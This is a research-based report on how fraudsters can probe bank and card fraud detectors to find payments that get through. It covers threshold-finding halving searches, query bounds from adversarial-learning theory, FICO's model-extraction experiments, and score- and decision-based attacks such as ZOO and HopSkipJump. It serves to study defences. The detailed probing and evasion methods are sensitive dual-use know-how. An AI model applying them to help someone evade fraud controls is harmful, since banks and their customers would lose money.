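# How much data an attacker needs to evade an AI fraud detector by probing it

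## How a fraud detector decides and what an attacker can see

A fraud detector is the combination of hand-written rules and trained models that a bank, card issuer or insurer uses to decide whether to block a payment, claim or application. A machine learning program fits the models to past records, each marked genuine or fraudulent, until they separate the two reasonably well. Criminals don't have millions of such records, as large institutions do, but anyone who can submit a payment can also watch what happens to it. In a probe (called a query in research papers), an attacker submits one attempt to a detector and observes the result. The probe budget is the number of probes an attacker can make before running out of money, cards, accounts or time. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies models whose inputs come partly from people trying to fool them, examines how far an attacker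 can get with little data and a limited probe budget.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) cites global payment fraud losses of $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. Many large European banks now use AI to detect fraud. In *AI and the euro area economy* (2026), a speech he gave as a member of the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), Lane reported 2025 data showing that nearly 90% of significant euro area banks, the large ones under direct ECB supervision, use AI. More than half use it to detect fraud and cybercrime, compared with around 50% for marketing, 40% for chatbots and 30% for credit scoring. The share for fraud alone may be lower because the category includes cybercrime, and an earlier count also suggests this. Ten banks with AI fraud detection took part in the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025*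 (2025). They made up about 26% of the significant banks that reported having such systems in production, which implies a total of around 38.

### One payment, from raw fields to a decision

When a customer sends €450 through a banking app, the bank first receives raw fields. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, uses two bank datasets. The main fields in them are the amount, the time, a user identifier, the beneficiary's account number (IBAN) and its country, the internet address and network of the connection, and a session number. Few of these fields mean much alone, since a €450 payment that is routine for one customer would be unheard of for another.

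The bank's software therefore looks up the customer's past activity and computes aggregated features from it, such as the number of payments in the last hour, the total sent in the last 30 days, how far this amount is from the customer's usual one, and whether the customer has ever paid this IBAN before. These can easily outnumber the features taken directly from the payment. One of the three feature sets that Carminati and colleagues selected has one direct feature, the amount, and 26 aggregated ones. Card issuers may also aggregate by terminal (the shop's card reader or online checkout), so a payment can look suspicious because of how other people's cards were used there.

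The enriched payment then goes through the rules and the model. A rule is a fixed condition that a person wrote, for instance "block any transfer above €10,000 from a device the customer has never used". The model produces a score that rises with suspicion, and the bank blocks the payment or sends it to review if the score reaches a threshold. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) defines the detector as a function f that returns 1 for a block and 0 for acceptance. A payment must pass both a rule part f_r and a data-driven part f_d, so f(x) = 0 only if f_r(x) = 0 and f_d(x) = 0. In this formulation, a block also stops the card.

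For f_d, the banks in the ECB workshops mostly used well-established techniques. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) names decision trees, which sort a payment through a series of yes-or-no questions, and neural networks. The workshop annex mentions gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. No participating bank used generative AI for fraud detection.

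In practice, decisions are less automatic than the formula suggests. At the workshop banks, fraud models run in real time and raise alerts that investigators follow up. All of these banks involve people, but at some a person makes the final decision, while at others a person checks it afterwards, for example when a client complains. An attacker's payment can therefore go through, be rejected, or wait in a queue.

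### Rare frauds, short queues and late labels

Fraudulent transactions totalled €179 million in 2025, or about one in every 10,000 payments, according to Central Bank of Ireland data reported in The Irish Times article *Bank of Ireland ‘accelerating’ AI’s role in fraud detection and financial guidance* (2026). At that rate, a detector that accepted every payment would be right about 99.99% of the time but catch no fraud.

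The low rate of fraud also explains why investigators review so few payments. If a bank handles a million payments a day, about 100 of them fraudulent, and its staff examine the 1% with the highest scores, they review 10,000 payments a day. Even if those included every fraud, staff would examine 99 genuine payments for each fraudulent one. Reviewing a larger share would cost more in salaries and annoy more customers while catching very little extra fraud, so software alone decides the other 990,000.

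Much of the research on fooling models concerns images, where the attacker usually tries to keep the alteration too small for a person to notice. Lunghi and colleagues argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that fraudsters don't need to do this, since people see only a few suspicious transactions. A payment that would look absurd to a person can still succeed if its score is low enough that nobody reviews it.

Research datasets contain far more fraud than the Irish figure suggests. Carminati and colleagues give 0.1% to 1% as the usual range for banking data. Their own two datasets, of 548,833 and 470,801 transactions, had been cleaned of fraud, and they added synthetic frauds, designed with banking experts, at about 1%. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the Irish one covers payments of all sorts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments raises about one false alarm per fraud at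 a 1% fraud rate, and about a hundred per fraud at the Irish rate, so a threshold that seems workable in an experiment may be unworkable for any bank.

A fraud model learns from payments labelled "genuine" or "fraudulent". The bank can quickly label payments in the review queue by calling the customer, but for the rest it has to wait until somebody complains. According to The Irish Times, Bank of Ireland now closes over four in five chargeback cases (refunds of card payments that the customer disputes) within three days of the customer raising the dispute, but a customer who reads statements once a month may take weeks to raise one. Frauds that nobody notices stay in the records as genuine. The newest data therefore have the least reliable labels, even though they would be the most useful for learning about a new kind of attack.

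Banks have to retrain the model despite this delay because of concept drift, the gradual change in what genuine and fraudulent payments look like. The model may not change between trainings. Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 workshop banks permits self-learning after deployment, because the banks want models that stay stable and auditable. The researchers warn against generalising from so small a sample. If the practice is widespread, an attacker faces a model that stays fixed for some time and then changes suddenly. Lunghi and colleagues note in *FRAUD-RLA* that updates may come too slowly to stop a fast attack, but that a pattern that worked last month may fail once the bank has updated its model.

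### A toy detector

An invented detector with three inputs makes the rest easier to follow. It computes

score = amount / €100 + 3 if the payee is new + 0.5 for each earlier payment attempt in the last hour

and blocks the payment when the score is 8 or more. A first payment to a new payee starts with 3 points, so the amount has to contribute the remaining 5, which happens at €500.

| Payment | Points before the amount counts | Blocked from |
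|---|---|---|
| First in the hour, known payee | 0 | €800 |
| First in the hour, new payee | 3 | €500 |
| New payee, after two attempts in the hour | 3 + 1 = 4 | €400 |

The inputs resemble three that Carminati and colleagues list: the amount, a flag for a new IBAN, and a count of payments over the last hour. The toy detector is otherwise much too simple. Real detectors have dozens of inputs, and in a tree or a neural network the effect of one input depends on the others, so no single line of arithmetic gives the limit.

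### What the attacker controls, knows and observes

*FRAUD-RLA* splits a transaction's features into three groups, x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩. The attacker chooses the controllable features x_c, such as the amount, and can see but not change the known features x_k, such as the card number. The unknown features x_u are mostly aggregates over a history the attacker has never seen.

In the toy detector, the attacker controls the amount. The new-payee flag, which adds 3 points, is for most purposes known and fixed, because the attacker wants the money in an account that the victim has never paid. The attacker knows how many of the recent attempts were their own, but not how many the customer made just before. Suppose an attacker who knows the formula perfectly sends €450 to a new payee, expecting a score of 7.5. If the customer paid two bills within the previous hour, the score is 8.5 and the detector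 blocks the payment.

Probing also changes the score that the attacker is trying to measure. If a thief starts at €600 and lowers the amount by €50 after each refusal, every attempt within the hour scores 9 points, because each reduction removes half a point and each new attempt adds it back.

How much of x_u is out of reach depends on the attacker. Carminati and colleagues assume a criminal who has infected the victim's device with malware, or has phished the login, and reads a month of past transactions from the banking application. A month is not a lot of data, since users with more than five transactions a month had an average of 18 and a median of 11. Lunghi and colleagues object in *FRAUD-RLA* that compromising a device is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, which limits how often anyone can do it. They add that where a detector also aggregates by terminal, the attacker would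 need to control the terminal as well. They also cite earlier work in which most fraudsters did not seem to adapt their first fraud on a stolen card to the cardholder's habits. The disagreement is largely about scale, because an attacker who targets one wealthy account could plausibly get a month of its history, but one working through a thousand stolen card numbers is much less likely to have that for each card.

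Even an attacker who fully knows the aggregated features cannot adjust them freely. The attacker submits raw payments, and some combinations of aggregates correspond to no raw payment. For example, a customer cannot have made zero payments today and also have sent €300 today. An algorithm that adjusts each aggregate separately can produce such combinations, so Carminati and colleagues consider the standard methods from image research not directly applicable to bank fraud.

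The feedback from a probe matters as much as the input. Score feedback gives the attacker the detector's number, while decision feedback shows only whether the attempt went through. For the toy detector, a payment of €450 to a new payee returns "7.5" with score feedback and "accepted" with decision feedback. The score shows that the payment is half a point below the detector's threshold, but the acceptance alone could mean a limit of €451 or €5,000. Published attacks exist for both situations, and Lunghi and colleagues in their 2023 survey regard dec下isions alone as the most realistic setting for many machine-learning services. Someone making a payment normally sees only the decision, and even a refusal can be hard to interpret because it may come from a rule, the model or an empty account.

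In the usual laboratory set-up, an attacker queries the model many times before submitting the finished attack. *FRAUD-RLA*, by Lunghi and colleagues, stresses that a fraud detector evaluates every probe as a real transaction, so each one is itself an attempted fraud that may earn the attacker money or lose them the card.

### Evasion, its neighbours, and levels of knowledge

This report concerns evasion, in which an attacker shapes a fraudulent input so that an already trained detector accepts it. Poisoning happens earlier and corrupts the data from which the model learns. For example, an attacker might plant records so that payments with a chosen feature later pass as genuine. The 2023 survey treats poisoning as a minor danger for payment fraud because outsiders generally cannot reach the training set, and even a large group would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the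 huge number a production system processes each day. In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model. The attacker may want only the copy, called a surrogate model, or may use it to test payments in private and find ones that evade the detector.

Researchers classify attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector. A black-box attacker does not know the model's parameters and has to rely on its answers or on a substitute model. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Carminati and colleagues define four attackers by what they know of five items: the training data, the feature set (how the bank aggregates transactions), the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the victim's past transactions.

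| Attacker | Training data | Feature set | Algorithm and parameters | Victim's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | full |
| Grey-box | no | yes | no | one month |
| Black-box with data | yes | no | no | full |
| Black-box | no, but a different transaction dataset | no | no | one month |

The white-box attacker might be a bank intern who collected all the information. Carminati and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption but keep it as a worst case. Computer security generally favours this approach because secrets leak, and a defence that depends on them is weak. *FRAUD-RLA* departs from that convention, arguing that stealing a detector's internals takes skill and does not scale, and that the trained weights change over time anyway.

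The attacker in the last row of the table knows nothing about the detector but has a month of the victim's payments and a dataset of other people's payments, perhaps from an old leak or another bank's records. The attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* has neither, but does know how the bank computes its features. Both papers describe black-box attacks, a term that refers to the attacker's ignorance of the model. Two black-box attackers can still differ by hundreds of thousands of transactions in the data they hold.

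## The claim that an attacker does not need a large training set

A common argument is that criminals have little need for a bank's data on millions of past payments, because they can find out what gets through by trying. Miller gives the popular version in *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, an essay on fraud against US government programmes. She describes a criminal network that uses AI to submit thousands of variations of a claim, notes which ones the agency pays and which it flags, and then submits claims that narrowly avoid being flagged. Miller calls each rejection "a free lesson". Her evidence comes from fraud investigators, who described networks that submit hundreds of scripted applications and move to call centres when the online forms fail. By their account, criminals vary their attempts, but Miller doesn't say how many attempts it takes to find one that pays.

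### Five things an attacker might need

"Data" can mean several things in this argument, and probes can stand in for some of them better than for others.

| What an attacker might need | Example with the toy detector | Can probing replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fraud data | Past payments marked genuine or fraudulent | Largely, since each answer labels one payment |
| Unlabelled genuine data | Other customers' ordinary payments | In part: accepted probes show what passes, not what customers usually do |
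| The victim's own history | Whom this customer has paid, and how often in the last hour | Hardly, since the attacker cannot separate its effect from that of the other inputs |
| Knowledge of the features | That the detector counts attempts per hour | In part, at the price of many more probes |
| Probes | Payments submitted, with their answers | n/a |

The claim that an attacker needs no large training set refers to labelled fraud data, so the attacker may still need any of the other four. The black-box attacker of Carminati and colleagues, for instance, lacks the bank's training data but has a month of the victim's payments. Genuine data without labels are also useful for mimicry, in which the attacker draws fraudulent transactions from a statistical model of genuine ones. Lunghi and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that mimicry can work without knowledge of the detector's features but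 works better with it.

Labels are the easiest part of a training set to do without, because each probe produces one. The label is the detector's verdict, which may be wrong about whether the payment is fraudulent, but the verdict is what the attacker cares about. An attacker who starts with no labelled data and sends a million probes ends up with a million labelled examples. Whether that counts as "not needing a training set" depends partly on how the phrase is defined, and it is more useful to ask how many probes the attacker needs.

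### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The bank has to classify every payment, whereas the attacker needs only one kind of payment that the detector accepts and that makes money.
2. The detector's answers show where such payments lie.
3. The attacker can afford the necessary probes.
4. A payment that worked once will work again.

### One profitable gap is enough

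A bank needs far more data than an attacker. At the Irish rate of one fraud in 10,000 payments, a bank needs about 100 million labelled payments to get 10,000 examples of fraud. Its model also has to work for every kind of customer, shop and amount, nearly all of which the attacker can ignore.

With enough attempts, an attacker can find a gap by guessing. Suppose a detector catches 95% of frauds and the attempts are independent, so that each has a 0.05 probability of success. The first success then takes 1/0.05 = 20 tries on average, and the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That chance reaches 95% at 59 tries. If the detector catches 99% of frauds, the average rises to 100 tries. An attacker who guesses learns nothing from the refusals, so one who does learn from them ought to need fewer tries.

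The average of 20 tries depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A catch rate of 95% is an average over all frauds, and it can hide large differences between them. Suppose the detector catches every fraud that goes to a new payee and misses only those that go to known payees, which make up 5% of the total. A thief who always pays new payees would then fail every time. Attempts on a single card are not independent either. If the first block stops the card, a thief who needs 20 tries on average also needs about 20 cards.

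The word "profitable" matters as much. Every detector has to accept some payments, or customers couldn't pay for anything. The toy detector accepts €4 to a new payee, but that is little use to a thief who paid €10 for the card details. Some fraudulent payments can therefore always get through, and a bank can only hope to control how much money a thief takes this way.

### Finding a limit by halving

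Suppose the attacker wants to find the largest amount that the toy detector will let through to a new payee, and knows only that the limit lies between €0 and €1,024. The attacker sends each probe from a different account with no recent activity, to a payee that the account has never paid. This keeps the attempt count at zero and the new-payee flag on, so only the amount varies.

The attacker first tries the middle of the range, €512, and the detector blocks it. The next probe, €256, passes. The attacker keeps halving the remaining range. The detector accepts €384, €448, €480 and €496, then blocks €504 and €500, then accepts €498 and €499. After these 10 probes, the attacker knows that the limit lies between €499 and €500. Ten probes are enough because each one halves the range and 1,024 = 2¹⁰. Finding the limit to the cent would take only seven more.

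The accepted probes also offset some of the cost of the search. Seven are accepted, for a total of €3,061, and the other three end in a block. The attacker learns most of what is useful early. After two probes, the attacker knows that €256 passes, and the remaining eight raise that amount to slightly less than double.

The result depends heavily on holding the other inputs constant. If the attacker sends all 10 probes from one account within an hour, each to a different new payee, every attempt adds half a point and lowers the limit by €50. The detector accepts €256 and €384 but blocks €448, €416 and everything after that, so the search closes in on €384. That figure is wrong for a first payment, for which the limit is €500. It is also wrong for the next payment, which the detector would block at any amount because the payee adds 3 points and the ten attempts add 5, making 8.

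Criminals have run searches of this kind by hand. Zoldi (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Gets Even Better With Defensive AI*, recalls how they tested the fixed rules that banks used before neural networks. If a bank stopped a $255 purchase at a grocery store, they would check whether it also stopped one for $245 or $199. Zoldi is chief analytics officer at FICO, a US company that sells credit scores and fraud detection software. He adds that criminals have had a harder time with neural networks because these combine so many inputs. How much harder depends on how the number of probes grows with the number of inputs, which theoretical work has examined.

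### Lowd and Meek on reverse engineering a classifier

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined the problem in a form that later work has kept. A classifier c assigns 1 (malicious) or 0 (not malicious) to an instance x, a list of n feature values. The attacker starts with one instance of each kind and can ask for the classification of any other. A cost function a(x) measures how far x falls short of the attacker's ideal instance. Lowd and Meek give the example of credit card fraud, where forgoing certain purchases may make detection less likely but also reduces the reward.

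The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost at which anything gets through:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

If a thief would ideally send €1,000 to a new payee, and each euro less adds one to the cost, the toy detector's MAC is just over 500. An attack succeeds fully if it finds an accepted instance whose cost equals the MAC, and succeeds within a factor k if the cost is at most k × MAC. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds a lowest-cost accepted instance using a number of queries polynomial in n and in the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting instances. A polynomial number grows like n² or n³, for example, rather than doubling with each added feature.

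Some classifiers are very hard for an attacker to probe. If a detector accepts only two combinations of n yes-or-no features, and the attacker starts with the less useful one, they can find the more useful one only by luck or by searching up to 2ⁿ combinations. Other classifiers are very easy to probe. Suppose a rule blocks a payment when the payee is new, the device is new and it is night. The attacker takes a blocked payment and changes one feature at a time. If changing a feature lets the payment through, that feature is part of the rule. This takes n queries. Many hand-written fraud rules have this form, which fits Zoldi's recollection that criminals learned them by hand.

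Linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold, are among the easy cases when the features are continuous. The attacker first changes the blocked instance into the accepted one, feature by feature, until the answer flips. The feature that flipped it must carry weight, and a halving search along that feature brings the attacker close to the boundary. From there the attacker varies each of the other features until the answer flips again, which gives its weight relative to the first. In the toy detector, one halving search finds a limit of €500 for new payees and another finds €800 for known ones, so after 20 probes the attacker knows that a new payee counts as much as an extra €300. The lowest-cost evasion then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method comes within any chosen percentage of the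 MAC.

With yes-or-no features, even finding out whether a given feature ever affects a linear classifier's answer is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. Yet if every change counts equally, an attacker can still get within twice the MAC. The method starts from an accepted instance and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the classifier still accepts the result. So an attacker can limit the changes needed to evade a classifier without being able to work out how it decides, which is good support for the claim that evasion takes less information than detection.

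Lowd and Meek also ran the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. Their attacker had one spam message, one legitimate message and a list of ordinary English words to add or remove. In half of the successful runs the disguised message cost at most 17% more than the best possible one. The two filters were a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, and the number of queries varied a great deal:

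| Words the attacker could change | Median queries, naive Bayes | Median queries, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

The slowest run took almost 6.5 million queries. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the attack never found a first feature that mattered, and the medians exclude those runs. The attacker started with two messages, while the filter was trained on half a million, so this is a clear case of an attacker without a training set. But with the full dictionary, the median attack on naive Bayes used more than half as many queries as the filter had training messages. Lowd and Meek point out that they designed their method for easy analysis, and that domain knowledge can significantly reduce the number of queries. Their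 attacker could also send test messages to their own account, where a blocked message did no harm.

### Evasion without learning the boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results beyond linear classifiers. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A classifier is convex-inducing if either the instances it blocks or the instances it accepts form a convex set. Linear classifiers qualify, and so do anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

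The attacker looks for an accepted instance with a cost of at most (1 + ε) × MAC, where ε is a small tolerance and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The number of queries this takes depends on D, the number of features, and L, the number of halvings needed to search along a single line. For a starting range G and a fixed tolerance η, L is log₂(G/η), rounded up. A range of €1,024 and a tolerance of €1 give the 10 probes in the halving example. Nelson and colleagues note that no method has a better worst case on a single line.

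When the blocked set is convex, the approach extends to many features. All instances with cost C or less form a diamond around the attacker's ideal, with 2D corners that each differ from the ideal in only one feature. If the detector blocks every corner, convexity means it blocks everything inside the diamond too, so the MAC is at least C. If it accepts any corner, the MAC is at most C. The attacker can therefore halve the range of possible costs by testing corners, and needs at most 2D × L queries. A refined version needs on the order of L + √L × D queries, and in the worst case any method needs at least the larger of D and L.

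One of Carminati and colleagues' feature sets had 27 features. With D = 27 and L = 10, the simple method needs at most 540 queries, the refined one needs at most 496, and any method needs at least 27 in the worst case. If the attacker can change only the amount and the time, the simple method needs at most 40 queries. The search is shorter when the attacker controls fewer features, but the best payment it can find may be worth less.

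When the accepted set is the convex one, the method of Nelson and colleagues needs more queries, about D⁵ ignoring logarithmic factors, and 27⁵ is over 14 million. If the blocked set is convex but the attacker's loss is the straight-line distance from the ideal, any method that guarantees near-optimal evasion needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with D.

Reconstructing the whole boundary of a general convex set also takes exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues avoid this because their attacker doesn't need to know how the detector behaves in most of the space. This gives the second premise a mathematical basis, at least for the detectors the theorems cover.

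### Where real fraud detectors depart from the theory

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features, can query any point, and faces a fixed detector that always gives the same answer to the same input. They acknowledge that in practice the answers may be noisy, the attacker may know only some of the features, and a query has to be a real object, such as an email, that produces the desired feature values.

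In payment fraud, that last obstacle undermines the core of the method. Each corner of the diamond differs from the ideal payment in only one feature, but an attacker can't change aggregated features one at a time, so most corners don't correspond to any possible payment. The attacker can still search over raw payments, but the guarantee applies only to a search over features.

Convexity is doubtful too, since the decision trees and neural networks that banks use need not produce a convex set. Suppose the toy detector also blocks payments from €200 to €300, because a recent wave of fraud used those amounts. An attacker using the halving search tries €512 and €256, is refused both times, and ends at a limit of €200 without learning that €499 would have passed. The attacker can still get a payment through, but for less than half the amount available.

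An accepted payment is also less informative to an attacker than it looks. Lunghi and colleagues point out that the card may still be blocked after investigators examine the payment. In his doctoral thesis, Lunghi tested some of the most common attacks from the wider literature and found that they work poorly in card fraud detection. He attributes this to a mismatch between the attackers they were designed for and those who commit card fraud.

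None of this proves that real detectors are hard to evade. The theorems give guarantees for the worst case, and an attacker without a guarantee may still do well. But one can't apply a figure such as 496 queries to a bank's detector.

### FICO's account of probes by the million

Zoldi's own account of the threat involves far more probing than the popular claim suggests. In it, criminals pose as a new merchant, compromise an existing merchant's system, or get into a bank's test systems. They then send test transactions, "millions at a time", receive a fraud score for each, and train a model that gives the same scores. With this copy they can try millions of variations in private and submit only the most promising. FICO's *We Need Defensive AI to Protect Us From AI Attacks*, an edited version of the article, repeats the account. Both versions say that AI-based attacks are already happening,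 but neither describes a particular case.

*Fraud Score Manipulation in Self-Defense of Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Learning* (Zoldi and Liu, 2021), a FICO patent, describes an adversary that used one million inquiries to build a copy of the neural network in Falcon, FICO's fraud detection platform. The adversary did not know Falcon's exact features and used simpler ones that a criminal data scientist might reasonably choose. With both models set to flag 1% of genuine transactions, 74% of the flagged transactions were the same, and the copy caught 80% of the frauds that Falcon caught.

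Zoldi and Liu then took later transactions and selected the frauds that the copy scored between 930 and 950, just below an assumed threshold of 950. Falcon scored 76% of these frauds (73% by value) below 950, so they would have got through.

These figures overstate what an attacker could do, as Zoldi and Liu say themselves. They trained the copy on a million real card transactions, with cardholder histories in the right order, and gave it the data fields most important to Falcon. A criminal would find such data very hard to obtain. Their simulated attacker also had score feedback on a million probes. The experiment shows that a copy can be useful to an attacker with these resources, but it is weak evidence about one who has only made-up test transactions and sees only "accepted" or "declined". FICO also has a commercial interest in the threat, since the patent is for a defence against it.

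A later FICO patent application, *Overly Optimistic Data Patterns And Learned Adversarial Latent Features* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2022), comes closer to the halving example. It describes a fraudster who can steal $40 but not $50, because the detector blocks the larger amount, and who then varies other parameters of the transaction until the $50 passes. This fraudster needs no copy of the model. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different aims. Reproducing a detector's scores across all sorts of transactions may well take a million probes, while improving on one payment that already works may take only a few dozen. Nelson and colleagues established the same contrast for convex sets.

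### Whether the attacker can pay for the probes

Theorists count the queries an attack needs but ignore what each one costs. They can call both 496 queries and 14 million queries "efficient", because both numbers are polynomial in the number of features. Lowd and Meek recognized this problem and asked what an attacker could learn by observation alone where test queries are prohibitively expensive.

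Payment fraud may be such a domain. If the attacker loses a card with each refused probe, as *FRAUD-RLA* assumes, even the halving search on the toy detector uses up three cards. Miller's "free lesson" fits a benefits application under an invented name better than a payment with a stolen card. Rejected applicants may even learn more than a cardholder would, because US agencies often have to give detailed reasons for a denial. The 2023 survey by Lunghi and colleagues left open how many cards an attacker would need to be a realistic threat.

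### Whether a success can be repeated

A single success is rarely worth the search, so the attacker has to be able to reuse it. The theorems assume a fixed detector, under which a payment that succeeded once will succeed again. In the toy detector, this can fail even when nobody changes the model. Suppose €499 to a new payee has just gone through from one account. A second €499 to the same payee gets a lower score, 5.49, because the payee is no longer new. On another customer's account, two recent bill payments are enough to make the detector block the same €499. The limit the attacker found applies only to accounts in a particular state, and an attacker without the victim's history cannot tell which accounts are in that state.

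A large probe budget helps here too. Lunghi and colleagues observe that an attacker with unlimited cards could use each card only once while studying the detector, which avoids the problem of late blocks, and could finish before customers' habits had changed enough to matter. An attacker with fewer cards takes longer to search and needs the results to stay valid for longer.

How long an attacker's findings stay useful depends on how often the defender updates the detector. Miller argues that government agencies are at a disadvantage because procurement cycles and reviews slow every change, while criminals can adapt daily. The fixed models at the ECB workshop banks also give a fast attacker some time. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge that defeats a classifier today would still be useful tomorrow, but left the question to later research. It depends partly on how close to the detector's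 limit the attacker goes. If the bank lowers the toy detector's threshold from 8 to 7.5, the limit for a new payee falls to €450. An attacker who had worked out that €499 was safe is now refused, but one who had settled for €400 can continue as before.

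## Searching for an accepted input with scores or decisions alone

Even without the convexity that Nelson and colleagues assume, an attacker can search by improving an attempt in small steps. With score feedback, the attacker works out which changes lower the score and makes more of them. With decision feedback, the attacker must first find the boundary between accepted and refused payments and then move along it, which takes many more probes. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, where a probe takes only a little computing time.

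### Estimating slopes from scores

Suppose the toy detector also adds 0.25 points for each hour a payment falls outside the customer's usual hours. As in the halving search, each probe comes from a different account with no recent activity and goes to a new payee. A €400 payment sent two hours outside the usual hours scores 4 + 3 + 0.5 = 7.5.

The attacker first varies the amount while keeping the time of day fixed. A €440 payment scores 7.9 and a €360 payment scores 7.1, so each euro adds 0.8/80 = 0.01 points. A €400 payment then scores 7.25 at one hour outside the customer's usual hours and 7.75 at three, so each hour adds 0.25 points. If the attacker knows that the threshold is 8, they can calculate from these four probes that any amount below €500 will pass during the customer's usual hours. The halving search needed 10 probes to find the limit for the amount alone.

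The general formula for the slope of the score f along feature i is

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where x is the list of features, h is a small change, and eᵢ means that only feature i changes. Mathematicians call this a finite difference. The slopes together form the gradient, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest, so the attacker moves the opposite way.

Each slope takes two probes, so an attacker needs 60 probes to measure one gradient of a detector with 30 features. One gradient was enough for the toy detector because its formula is a plain sum. In a neural network the slopes change as the input changes, so the attacker has to take a small step and measure them again. Twenty steps take 1,200 probes. If the attacker can change only three of the 30 features, each step takes six probes and 20 steps take 120.

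*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) applied this formula to image classifiers. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. The target classifier, Inception-v3, takes images with 268,203 colour values, so one full gradient would need 536,406 evaluations. ZOO avoids this by updating 128 values per round and searching over a coarser grid of changes. With a limit of 1,500 rounds per image, or 384,000 evaluations, it fooled the classifier on 88.9% of 150 images. One difficult image took 15,227 rounds, or almost 3.9 million evaluations, before the classifier first gave it the intended label, grand piano.

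Sampling methods change all the features at once. *Natural evolutionary strategies*, or NES, draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, measures the score a short way along each, and averages the directions with the scores as weights. For normally distributed directions and a step of size σ, the estimate is

g ≈ (1/nσ) · Σ f(x + σuⱼ) · uⱼ

The average gives more weight to directions that raise the score, so it points roughly toward higher scores. The attacker chooses the number of probes, n, instead of needing two per feature. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that NES estimates gradients for images in far fewer queries than finite differences do. Its successor, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), extends the approach to classifiers that return only a ranked list of their top labels. The reduction is probably much smaller for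 30 features than for 268,203, because finite differences need only 60 probes for 30 features and an average over a handful of random directions is noisy.

### Moving along the boundary with decisions alone

Finite differences are nearly useless when the attacker sees only decisions. In the example above, the toy detector accepts both €360 and €440, so the attacker sees no difference between them. The attacker learns something from a small change only when the input is close enough to the boundary for that change to turn an acceptance into a refusal.

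Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which begins at a point the classifier already gets wrong. For images this can be random noise. A thief might want to send €700 to a new payee four hours outside the usual hours, which scores 11, and could start from a payment of €100 within them, which scores 4. The attack then repeats these steps:

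1. Change the current accepted payment at random, while keeping it equally far from the wanted payment.
2. If the detector accepts the change, move slightly closer to the wanted payment and probe again.
3. Keep the new payment if the detector accepts it. Otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Adjust the size of the steps.

The attack adjusts its step size so that about half of the sideways changes in step 1 pass, which is the rate expected near a roughly flat boundary. If far fewer pass, the steps are too large and the attack shortens them. About half of the sideways probes therefore fail by design, and the moves that succeed are small.

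Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the refused probes as well. Their method, usually called HopSkipJump, works as follows on the same two payments:

1. Run a halving search on the line between the accepted payment and the wanted one. The midpoint, €400 at two hours outside, scores 7.5 and passes. The next probe, €550 at three hours, scores 9.25 and fails. The search closes in on about €443 at 2.3 hours.
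2. Send B small random variations of this boundary payment. Count each acceptance as +1 and each refusal as −1, multiply each direction by its answer, and average the results. The average points towards the accepted side.
3. Move in that direction, halving the step until the detector accepts the payment.
4. Run another halving search from there towards the wanted payment, which ends at a boundary point closer to it, and repeat.

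Step 2 uses most of the probes because each answer shows only which side of the boundary the attempt fell on, so the attacker has to average many answers to estimate a direction. Chen and colleagues use 100 random variations in the first round and increase the number with the square root of the round. Twenty rounds use about 6,170 probes for step 2 alone, compared with 1,200 for 20 finite-difference steps over 30 features. They chose these settings for images, and an attacker with few features to vary could try smaller batches.

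The published results give the distance between the altered image and the original after a fixed number of queries. These are the medians for a standard neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each:

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

HopSkipJump got closer with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On larger photographs it was still improving after 25,000.

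Later attacks have made these counts largely out of date. *QEBA* (2020) reduces them by drawing the random variations from a small set of promising directions, and *ADBA* (2024) reduces them by comparing directions against an approximate boundary instead of locating the exact one each time. The ideas weren't entirely new in 2019. *SurFree* (2021) traces the halving search, the gradient estimate at the boundary and the restriction to fewer dimensions to research on protected images that began in 1997.

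### What changes when the input is a transaction

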